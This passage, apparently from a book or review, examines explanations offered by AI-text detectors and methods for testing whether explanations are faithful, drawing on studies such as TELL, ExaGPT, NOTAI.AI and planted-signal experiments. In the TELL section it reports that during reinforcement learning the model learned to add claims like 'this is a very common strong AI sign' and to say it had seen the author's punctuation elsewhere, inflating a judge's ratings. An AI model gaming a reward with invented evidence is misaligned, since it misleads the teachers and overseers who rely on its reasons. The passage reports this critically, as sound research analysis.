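Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the information an ideal decision-maker could have used. In the other, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. They could do this well without help, and the explanations offered almost no information they had not already used. The effects on accuracy fitted this pattern. For books and beers, no type of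 explanation changed accuracy by more than two percentage points.

For the hotel reviews, all three types of explanation helped:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews as examples | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Random highlighting contains no information about the classifier or the review, yet it produced most of the gain that LIME did, perhaps because it made people read more carefully. The confidence intervals also overlap, so LIME's choice of words may have added only three points, or even nothing. In a trial that compared LIME only with no explanation, all ten points would have seemed to come from its choice of words.

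## Detectors trained to show their own evidence

Random highlighting can improve people's decisions, but it cannot show them why a detector flagged a text. Some commercial detectors provide highlights that are more informative but do not explain the verdict either. Pangram highlights phrases that are much more common in AI text than in human text. In *Can you avoid AI detection through editing*, Pangram explains that it computes these highlights after the prediction, that its prediction model does not use them directly, and that removing the phrases will not lower the AI score. Its chief executive, Max Spero, calls the classifier a black box, according to The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*.

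GPTZero, another commercial detector, used to display six measurements beside each verdict, including readability and perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts*, tested whether these measurements could account for the verdicts by training four simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from them. None of the classifiers reached 80% accuracy, so the verdicts probably depended on something users did not see, although a more flexible classifier might have done better. According to GPTZero's *AI patterns*, the company also offers a scan that matches sentences to patterns common in AI text and explains each match in plain language. The same test would show how far these matches account for the verdicts.

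### How TELL learned to annotate

TELL, the detector that Creo and Ranganath trained on authorship annotations, is a language model that copies out the text it receives and inserts its evidence as notes. After a telling phrase, it notes whether the phrase points to AI or human authorship, gives a reason, and adds a score from 0 to 1. The output ends with a verdict on the whole text in the same form. In one example, TELL marked the title and section number of a non-existent law as invented authority and gave the note a score of 0.90.

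Creo and Ranganath knew of no collection of texts with notes like these, so they had another language model, GPT-5.5, write them. GPT-5.5 received a human text and an AI-edited version of it, both labeled, and annotated one of them, using the other as secret context that the notes must not mention. Most notes had to support the known label, while 20% to 40% had to count against it. Creo and Ranganath limited this set to 2,000 examples because they only wanted to teach the format.

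They built another 316 examples from 100 of the articles that Russell and colleagues had shown to their five experts. The experts had commented on each article as a whole without marking passages, so they gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 an article, its true label and an expert's comment. The models looked for phrases that fitted the comment and wrote the notes in the expert's voice.

Training on these examples taught the model the format but not much about detection. Creo and Ranganath then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task several times and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. Another language model, Grok-4.1-Fast, rated how credible each reason was. The reward for a reason was this rating, adjusted for length and repetition. The reward for labelling a phrase as AI or human also depended on whether the label matched the text's true origin.

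If the model is confidently wrong about a text, all its attempts fail and training has nothing to reinforce. Creo and Ranganath therefore gave the model the true label before some attempts. They had already trained it to make its verdict follow a stated label, using pairs of examples in which one stated the correct label and the other an incorrect one.

### Reasons written with the answer known

GPT-5.5 was told who had written each text and had to write notes explaining that label, whether or not the text contained good reasons for it.

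People who don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a text often find no convincing evidence either way. Ji and colleagues had three computer science students label 200 texts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, as human, machine or undecided, and explain their choices. At first, the students agreed little more than they would have by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, they correctly labelled 106 texts as human or machine and left the other 94 undecided, including 79 written by ChatGPT. The instructions for TELL's training data would have required GPT-5.5 to write notes on each of those 79 that mostly pointed to machine authorship.

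TELL has to mark at least one phrase in every text. Creo and Ranganath report that they could not identify any specific sign of AI or human authorship in many of the failed cases they inspected. A teacher who receives a list of notes on such a text cannot know that the evidence is weak.

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study did not know who had written the articles, so their comments were genuine attempts to explain their own judgements. But the language models that later chose the matching phrases had been given the label. The experts were also explaining only their own judgements, and TELL may judge the articles differently.

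Reinforcement learning did not remove this problem, because Grok-4.1-Fast rated the reasons without any information about how TELL had reached its verdict. A false but credible reason was rewarded as much as a true one. During training, TELL began adding "this is a very common strong AI sign" to its notes, which raised their ratings. It also wrote that it had seen the author's punctuation in other texts. Creo and Ranganath noticed these additions and changed Grok's instructions, but Grok still could not check a reason against TELL's computation.

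The numbers beside the notes have a similar weakness. The instructions to GPT-5.5 defined the number as how much a phrase should influence the decision. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward for a number $\hat s$ was

$$1-|\hat s-c|,$$

where $c$ is the judge's credibility rating. The 0.90 beside the invented law is therefore largely a prediction of how credible a judge would find the note. It need not reflect how much the phrase affected the verdict.

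### Accuracy and false alarms

Creo and Ranganath tested TELL on 5,000 texts, half of them AI-written, and compared it with 15 other detectors. These were the four best by AUROC:

| Detector | AUROC | AI texts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| TELL | 0.927 | 63.8% |
| MAGE | 0.913 | 4.2% |
| Pangram EditLens | 0.911 | 58.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.861 | 59.0% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TELL had reached only 0.638 after the initial training on annotated examples, so most of its ability came from reinforcement learning.

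The last column uses a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human texts. At that threshold, TELL flagged about 25 of the 2,500 human texts and caught about 1,595 of the 2,500 AI texts. AUROC alone is not enough to judge a detector. MAGE usually scores AI texts above human ones, but some human texts score so high that keeping false alarms to 1% means missing almost all the AI texts.

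TELL's lead in AUROC over MAGE and EditLens is not statistically significant. TELL also had the advantage of training on texts from the same ten public sources as the test. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, if 100 of 1,000 school essays are AI-written, TELL would catch about 64 of them and wrongly flag about nine of the other 900, so roughly one flagged essay in eight would be a pupil's own work.

These figures test the step from text to verdict. They would be the same if every note were false.

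### Judging explanations with language models

Creo and Ranganath tested the explanations on the 200 articles from Russell and colleagues' collection that had not supplied training examples. For each article, five language models ranked TELL's overall comment and the five experts' comments by how convincing they were, without being told the source of the comments or the article. The models did not evaluate TELL's notes on individual phrases.

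TELL's comment beat an expert's in 72.3% of comparisons on average (95% confidence interval: 68.3% to 76.2%). Its win rate ranged from 66.3% to 78.3% across judges, and was 74.1% with GPT-OSS-120B, the model from which Creo and Ranganath had trained TELL. They used no human judges, which they attribute to budget constraints.

Language models tend to rank text higher when it sounds like their own. To reduce this bias, Creo and Ranganath used the model behind TELL to rewrite the experts' comments in TELL's style, with the content meant to stay the same. In the one example they print in full, the content changed. One expert had pointed out that the article used "researchers don't agree on" where an AI would have written "disagree", but the rewritten comment said that the article avoids "don't agree on". Another expert had mentioned professors. The rewrite changed this to "instructors", and the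 judge then wrote that the article contained no such claims about instructors. It ranked this comment last and TELL's first. One example does not show how often this happened, but such errors would raise TELL's win rate.

The judges' instructions listed five criteria: concreteness, falsifiability, coherence, plausibility and grounding. A concrete comment refers to details of the particular article. Its faithfulness is easier to test than that of a comment like "it sounds generic", because an experimenter can remove a phrase it names and check whether the verdict changes. Concreteness alone does not show that the phrase influenced the verdict.

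The instructions define a claim as falsifiable if a sceptical reader can check it in the article. A reader can check there whether a sentence appears twice, but not whether the repetition affected TELL. A comment is coherent if its evidence supports its own conclusion. This can easily be true of an invented explanation, and it might not be true of an accurate description of an erratic detector.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Scoring an explanation on grounding, meaning its fit with the article's genre and with general knowledge, can even count against a faithful one. The instructions for the judge in training recommend a credibility of 0.20 for a note that calls British spelling typical of AI. If TELL did rely on British spelling, a note naming it would have earned less than a note naming a more plausible feature.

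A judge can apply all five criteria without running TELL, so the 72.3% measures how convincing language models find the comments, which is close to what TELL's training rewarded.

### Whether the notes produce the verdict

Creo and Ranganath describe explanation as inherent to TELL, whereas methods such as SHAP explain a score after the model has produced it. On the code page for *TELL*, they write that the model combines judgements on individual phrases to produce the final verdict.

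A language model writes from left to right, so the notes can influence the verdict that follows them. But the model has the whole text from the beginning, and its internal state may favour one verdict before it writes the first note. During training, when it received the label in advance, it certainly had the verdict before it wrote the notes.

The published examples do not suggest a fixed formula for combining the notes into a verdict. TELL marked five phrases in the opening of *Harry Potter* as human, with numbers averaging 0.45, and gave a verdict of 92% human. It marked three phrases in a paragraph about school gardens as AI, with numbers averaging 0.87, and gave a verdict of 87% AI. If these lists of phrases are complete, neither the average nor the sum of the numbers explains both verdicts.

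One could test whether TELL's verdict depends on the phrases it marks by removing them, running TELL again, and comparing the change in the verdict with the change after removing unmarked phrases of the same length. A larger change after removing the marked phrases would show that the verdict depends on them, but not that the stated reasons are right. For example, TELL marked a sentence that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, citing both the wrong geography and the polished travel writing. Replacing "Berlin" with "Paris" would correct the fact and leave the style almost unchanged, which would help separate the two reasons.

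Another test would leave the text alone and change the notes, either by reversing the labels on the marked phrases or by deleting the notes, and then have the model continue to a verdict. If the verdict stayed the same, it would not depend on the notes. Creo and Ranganath's paper reports neither test, but they have published the model, so others could run both.

### Evidence that determines the verdict

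Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *ExaGPT*, built a detector whose verdict is a simple calculation from the examples it displays. It needs a datastore, a collection of texts with known authorship. For every passage of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in a new text, ExaGPT finds the ten most similar passages in the datastore. It then divides the text into non-overlapping passages, favouring long ones with close matches. The score of a passage is the share of its ten matches that come from AI texts, and the score of the whole text is the average over its $H$ passages:

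$$P_{\text{overall}}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}P(t_h).$$

If a text has three passages with nine, six and three AI matches out of ten, its score is the average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.6. ExaGPT classifies the text as AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. A user can repeat the calculation from the matches, and changing the matches' labels would change the score. Unlike with TELL, no experiment is therefore needed to check that the displayed evidence determines the verdict. The user still cannot see why ExaGPT counts two passages as similar, because the comparison uses BERT's internal representations.

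An explanation can also be faithful when the classification it explains is nearly worthless. On how-to articles, with GPT-4 as the AI author, ExaGPT had an AUROC of 0.988 when the datastore contained other how-to articles and 0.929 when it mixed four kinds of text. With a datastore of Wikipedia texts, the AUROC was 0.541, hardly better than guessing. The displayed matches determined the score just as exactly with the Wikipedia datastore as with the how-to one.

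Koike and colleagues also tested whether the evidence helps people recognise a wrong verdict. Four people with a background in language technology saw verdicts with the evidence for them and judged whether each verdict was correct. Each of four detectors supplied 96 verdicts, half of them wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Detector and evidence | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| ExaGPT, similar passages | 61.5% |
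| LR-GLTR, features computed from word probabilities | 57.3% |
| DNA-GPT, overlaps with newly generated text | 53.1% |
| RoBERTa, SHAP scores | 47.9% |

With ExaGPT's evidence, 59 of 96 judgements were correct, which guessing would rarely produce. That is only four more than with LR-GLTR, too few to show a real difference. No group judged the verdicts without evidence, so some of the correct answers may have come from reading the texts. The experiment is still closer to a teacher's problem than TELL's ranking is, because it tests whether people can tell when to distrust a detector. Koike and colleagues found that the matches for long passages tended to be less similar when ExaGPT's verdict was wrong, which could serve as a warning sign.

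### Putting attributions into words

*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models to detect AI text and to explain the result. The detector is an XGBoost classifier with 22 features. Fifteen describe style and readability, such as average word length, and six measure how predictable individual sentences are to a language model. The last is the score from another AI-text detector, a neural network. A version of SHAP for tree-based models computes each feature's contribution, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, describes the largest contributions in plain language.

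The contributions added up almost exactly to the classifier's output before it was converted to a probability. But as in the example of the two lenders, the total can be correct even when the credit is divided incorrectly.

Two other language models then checked 500 of the written explanations against the contributions and feature values that Gemma had received. To pass, an explanation had to give the right directions and values, have a summary consistent with the prediction, add no unsupported claims, and not state as fact who wrote the text. One judge, a smaller Gemma model, passed 98.6% of the explanations. The other, Qwen, gave 46 unreadable answers and passed 94.5% of the rest, or about 86% of all 500 if the unreadable answers are counted as failures.

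The two judges gave the same answer in 93.8% of the cases they both judged. Since both approved nearly everything, they would have agreed almost as often by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.103. The reported rates imply that the judges agreed on only about two rejections. Most explanations that one judge rejected were therefore approved by the other, and one of them must have been wrong each time. The high pass rates suggest that the explanations are usually accurate, but they do not show that these judges can reliably find the inaccurate ones.

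In this test, an explanation is "faithful" if it matches the supplied contributions. That is a narrower question than the one Creo and Ranganath's judges answered, but it is at least about the detector's evidence, and a fluent explanation with a wrong value should fail. The judges in this test did not check whether SHAP had divided credit among the features correctly, or whether those features indicate authorship.

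Some of the evidence also needs explaining. The neural network's score had the second-largest average contribution of the 22 features. An explanation that cites this score is correct about what XGBoost used, but the network is itself a detector, and the user still doesn't know why it gave that score. In the RAID texts that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used, the network gave 27.6% of the human texts a score of at least 0.5, so there is reason to question its scores.

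The NOTAI.AI website lets users select features and see an adjusted probability without them. It does this by subtracting their contributions $\varphi_i$ from the classifier's output $\ell$:

$$\ell'=\ell-\sum_i\varphi_i.$$

With an output of 2, the probability of AI authorship is 88%. Subtracting a contribution of 1.5 leaves 0.5, which is a probability of 62%. The website does not run the classifier again, and a note beside the result warns users that the new figure is not what the classifier would predict without those features. In a tree-based model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so the real change could be larger or smaller. A user who suspects that long words caused the verdict can replace some of them and submit the text again, although this will probably change several other features too.

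## Tests in which the evidence a classifier uses is known

Removing a few words and running a detector again can show that those words mattered, but not what else the detector relied on. An experimenter can instead choose what a classifier will rely on, by planting a spurious signal in its training data, and then check whether explanations point to that signal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays and photographs of dogs. They ask whether explanations would alert an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

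### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

They planted three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In one task, sorting hand X-rays into five age categories, they added the tag only to the pre-puberty training images. A network trained on these images can learn to answer "pre-puberty" whenever the tag is present.

They confirmed that a network had learned this before they explained any of its answers. For images without the signal, they computed

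$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x+\text{signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$ and $j$ is the class that went with the signal in training. A score of 0.85 means that adding the signal changes the answer to $j$ for 85% of the images that the network had placed in other classes. Networks above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal. Networks below 0.1 for every class and all three signals counted as normal.

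The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Four gradient methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) map the important pixels. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, such as a clinical sign. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the network's error for a given test image. All of these use the network's internals, so they have more information than a method that is given only recorded predictions.

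Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores across the four gradient methods when the signal was the tag.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
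| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Both networks, on tagged images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Both networks, on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps for tagged images usually pointed to the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they also pointed to it when the network did not (second row). For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better with the normal network (0.76) than with the tag-reliant one (0.71), so an engineer who already suspected the tag could not have used a highlighted tag to tell which network she had.

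Some of these false alarms may reflect a real effect of the tag. A network counts as normal if its answer rarely changes to another class when the tag appears, but the tag could still shift its scores a little, and gradients respond to small shifts. Two mostly dark maps may also look alike regardless of what they highlight.

The engineer's main difficulty is that she does not suspect the tag, so she may explain only images without it, and a map cannot highlight something that is not in the image. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that the maps would not reveal the problem. By their own scale, however, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar for most of the methods, so the tag had some effect on the maps. The engineer could hardly use this difference, because she has no normal network for comparison, and two normal networks might differ just as much, as different architectures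 did in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study of image ratings.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the maps, but only when the user had included them among the concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores of ordinary concepts alone, they found no statistically significant difference between the normal networks and the others. Influence functions ranked more of the training images containing the signal near the top when the network relied on it, but again the user has to pick a test image that contains the signal. The top-ranked images also tend to belong to the same class as the test image, which could wrongly reassure the user.

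The gradient methods and TCAV failed to detect reliance on background blur even when the experimenters tested for it directly. A likely reason is that a map marks places, while blur is a property of the whole background. A user who sees a highlighted background may think of grass or furniture before focus. Colin and colleagues found the same problem with the foxes, where highlighting the ears did not show people which ear shape mattered.

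### Would you deploy this network?

Adebayo and colleagues then showed a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. Some participants saw explanations and others only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

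| | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the defective network, and only when they had been given the warning. Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective when the signal is unknown, which is fair if the aim is to stop a bad deployment. But all three kinds of explanation lowered the unwarned participants' median rating of the defective network from 4 to 3, which the researchers report as statistically significant. With influence functions, people were just as hesitant about the normal network, so their doubts had nothing to do with the defect. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median was one point lower for the defective network than for the normal one.

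### Networks with weights set by hand

The spurious score shows that a network uses the tag, but not that it uses only the tag, yet the reference map in the first row assigns all the importance to the tag. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that such assumptions can fail. They designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on them. Their tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation of this network would have scored lower for leaving out the centre if it had been judged against the features the designers had intended.

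They therefore designed the network as well as the data, setting every weight by hand. In their main task, each image contains patches of different colours on a plain background, and the network names the colour that covers the most pixels. Its first layers recognise exact colours. For each of a pixel's red, green and blue values, a small circuit outputs 1 if the value is the required one and 0 if it is not. The network combines the three outputs as

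$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R+I_G+I_B-2),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour. Every pixel in a patch therefore affects the output, all of them equally, while the background has no effect. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, comparable in size to a small trained network.

Zhang and colleagues scored each attribution by how well it matched the relevant pixels, using a version of the F1 score with a pass mark of 0.5. The results depended heavily on settings that users often leave at their defaults. Integrated Gradients, which compares an image with a blank reference, failed when the reference was black and passed when it had the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a version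 of SHAP for deep networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong, so neighbouring pixels of the same colour could count for and against the same answer. Grad-CAM passed as a method for finding pixels that support the answer.

A pass shows only that a method can explain this network correctly. A failure is more informative, because a method that is supposed to work for any network of this type should work for this one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones.

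They also used the known answers to check the deletion and insertion scores. In one version of the network, unfamiliar colours caused arbitrary changes in the output, much as unusual inputs do in trained networks. In that version, the ranking of methods by insertion score had a correlation of 0.02 with their ranking by the true features, compared with 0.42 when unfamiliar colours had no effect. For deletion, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.61. This weakens the evidence for DFAX, whose lead over other methods depends on the same two scores, computed with random masks.

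Even if a data-driven method passed the colour task, the result would be hard to interpret. The network always outputs the right colour, so its outputs are identical to the labels. A program that counted which pixel colours go with which label could therefore find the relevant pixels without any information about the network.

### Randomising the network

An older check, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and others, 2018), does test whether an explanation depends on the network. It replaces the network's weights with random ones, which erases everything the network learned. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have been describing what the network learned.

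A method that works only from recorded predictions will pass this check almost automatically, because random weights change the predictions and therefore the explanation. For example, suppose the detector uses only word A, but word B always accompanies A. For a text with both words, DFAX gives each a score of 1.0. If the randomised detector flags half of all texts regardless of their words, both scores fall to about zero. DFAX passes, even though its original scores credited B as much as A and would have been the same for a detector that uses only B. The check shows that the explanation depends on the predictions, but not that it depends on how the classifier reaches them.

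The randomisation check can expose a method that learns from true labels instead of the network's predictions. With two classes, however, a change in the predicted class reverses the sign of every DFAX score, even if the stored labels are the same as before. The explanation then appears to respond to the network when only the class it refers to has changed. The experimenter should therefore look at inputs whose predicted class stays the same after randomisation, because scores based on true labels will not change on those inputs.

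### Two classifiers with the same answers

A more decisive test for a data-driven method uses two classifiers that give the same answers but rely on different features. An experimenter could start with texts in which words A and B always occur together, and build one detector that uses only A and another that uses only B. Setting the weights by hand would guarantee this. The experimenter could also train each detector on texts in which the other word occurs at random, then confirm the result on texts with only one of the words, much as Adebayo and colleagues did by adding the tag. Given the original texts and each detector's answers, the explanation method would have to identify the word that each detector uses.

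The method has to get both detectors right, and choosing at random does not help much. A method that has only the recorded answers receives two identical records, so it must name A with the same probability $p$ for both detectors. Its chance of being right about both is

$$p(1-p)\le\tfrac14.$$

Such methods therefore need no experiment with perfect agreement, but imperfect agreement is worth testing. If the two words are both present or both absent in 99.9% of texts, a record of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of containing no conflicting texts, meaning texts with just one of the words. At 99% agreement, a record of that size almost always contains some. The experimenter could lower the agreement step by step and count how many conflicting texts each method needs before it reliably names the right word. An auditor with a fixed table could then check whether the table contains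 enough of them.

Frye and colleagues' census experiment is similar to this kind of test. Interventional Shapley values distinguished two networks with nearly identical predictions, while conditional values barely distinguished them. The last row of the table of maps makes a related comparison, between a network that relies on the tag and a normal one, on images without the tag. However, the similarity of two maps does not show whether either is right.

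### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that resembles forward simulation without the people. If an explanation describes how each feature moves a model's output, adding up the effects should reproduce the output on new inputs. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, $c_j$, which gives the effect of every value the feature can take, and compute

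$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Only the constant $\alpha_0$ is fitted to the data, so the rest of $g$ must come from the explanation. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 if $g$ matches the model's outputs perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always giving their average.

Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one feature to a given value throughout the data and averages the model's output. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in output over small steps in the feature. On 13 real datasets and four types of model, the average $R^2$ was 0.798 for SHAP, 0.713 for ALE, 0.702 for PDP and 0.540 for LIME. When they shuffled the values along each curve, every method's score became negative, so the score depends on what the explanation contains.

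SHAP's lead depends on whether the features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible approximation of the model by separate feature effects. PDP was ahead of SHAP on each of five artificial datasets with independent features, by an average of 0.005. SHAP was ahead on 12 of the 13 real datasets, whose features are correlated.

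An explanation can score high even if it is based on features the model doesn't use. In the earlier example, the detector uses only A, but A and B always occur together. An explanation that attributes the answers to B, adding 0.5 when B is present and subtracting 0.5 when it is absent, reproduces every answer and has an $R^2$ of 1. A faithful explanation can also score zero. In the XOR example with two bits, each bit's Shapley value is 0.25 for a "yes" and −0.25 for a "no". These values cancel out when averaged over all inputs in which the first bit is on, so the curve is flat and the score is zero.

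One of Selbæk and Hammer's controls shows the first problem in real data. They dropped the explanations and drew each curve by averaging the model's recorded outputs over ranges of a feature. With one fitted coefficient per curve, this reached 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP, 0.806 for ALE, 0.805 for PDP and 0.762 for LIME. Selbæk and Hammer use the control to show that the attributions add something beyond the averaging, which is true for SHAP. But the averaging scored nearly as high as SHAP, the best method, and higher than LIME, which queries the model.

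### Testing the measures

Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether measures of explanation quality can distinguish damaged explanations from intact ones. They either shuffled the curves or added increasing amounts of noise, measured in multiples of each curve's variation. They then recorded how often each measure scored the intact version as better, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Measure | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
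|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| $R^2$ of the rebuilt predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation tests whether the total score of a group of features rises and falls with the change in output when those features are replaced. Infidelity measures the gap between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change. It usually gave the shuffled explanation a better value, perhaps because shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects intact. Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the scores are on a few features, and noise tends to concentrate them. They were not meant to measure faithfulness, but a developer who takes a better value to mean a better explanation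 would be wrong about two times in three.

It is easier to detect that an explanation has been damaged than that it was wrong from the start. Max-sensitivity, for example, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a method that returned the same scores for every input would get a perfect result.

Some disagreement between measures would remain even if everyone knew exactly how the classifier worked. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures of faithfulness in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. All eight require running the model on altered inputs, so the auditor with a fixed table could not compute them. The $R^2$ test needs only recorded outputs for inputs that the explanation method has not used.

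One test uses a small model with four features whose relevant outputs are all known. The model outputs 20 for the test input, and removing the features one at a time lowers this by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The test compares three explanations of the output. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are calculated from only the two features with the highest scores.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
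|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points. Removing the third explanation's top two features loses 19 points, more than removing the top two of either of the others. More data about the model would not settle which explanation is best. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims, and that a list of scores does not specify which claim is being made.

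Their main case is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved one. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

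Ranking the reasons by what each correction would achieve alone is also flawed. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would be listed as a reason. In both examples, as in AttributionLab, the complete rule is known. That tells us which features the model uses, but the order in which to list them depends on the notice's purpose.

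### Finding spurious signals in a dataset

Some users care more about the data than about any particular classifier. A researcher who assembles a collection of labelled texts wants to know whether punctuation is correlated with the label "toxic", because any detector trained on the collection might learn to use it. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, developed a method for finding such signals, which they call artefacts. It finds the training texts that most influenced a prediction and highlights the words that made them influential. It can therefore reveal a pattern in the training data that is absent from the text being classified, which the maps of untagged X-rays could not do.

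Pezeshkpour and colleagues applied it to a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Apart from words on a list of hate-speech terms, the most prominent items for misclassified tweets were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Two methods that only measure associations between words and labels also ranked some of these highly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that such methods cannot show whether a model uses an association, so they checked by masking. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

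They also found a signal that a count of single words would miss. In a collection of yes-or-no questions, the texts that most influenced a prediction often had the same structure as the question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Rewording this as "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23% of the model's predictions.

In a user study, nine graduate students looked for signals that the researchers had planted in film reviews, such as particular adjectives or first names. For each task they saw ten misclassified reviews with one type of explanation, and they could test their guesses on the model. They identified 47.0% of the signals with the combined method, 31.6% with Integrated Gradients and 3.7% with the influential training reviews alone. Like the unwarned participants who judged the dog classifier, the students did not know the signals in advance, but their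 task was easier because they knew that there were signals to find and that the signals were particular words.
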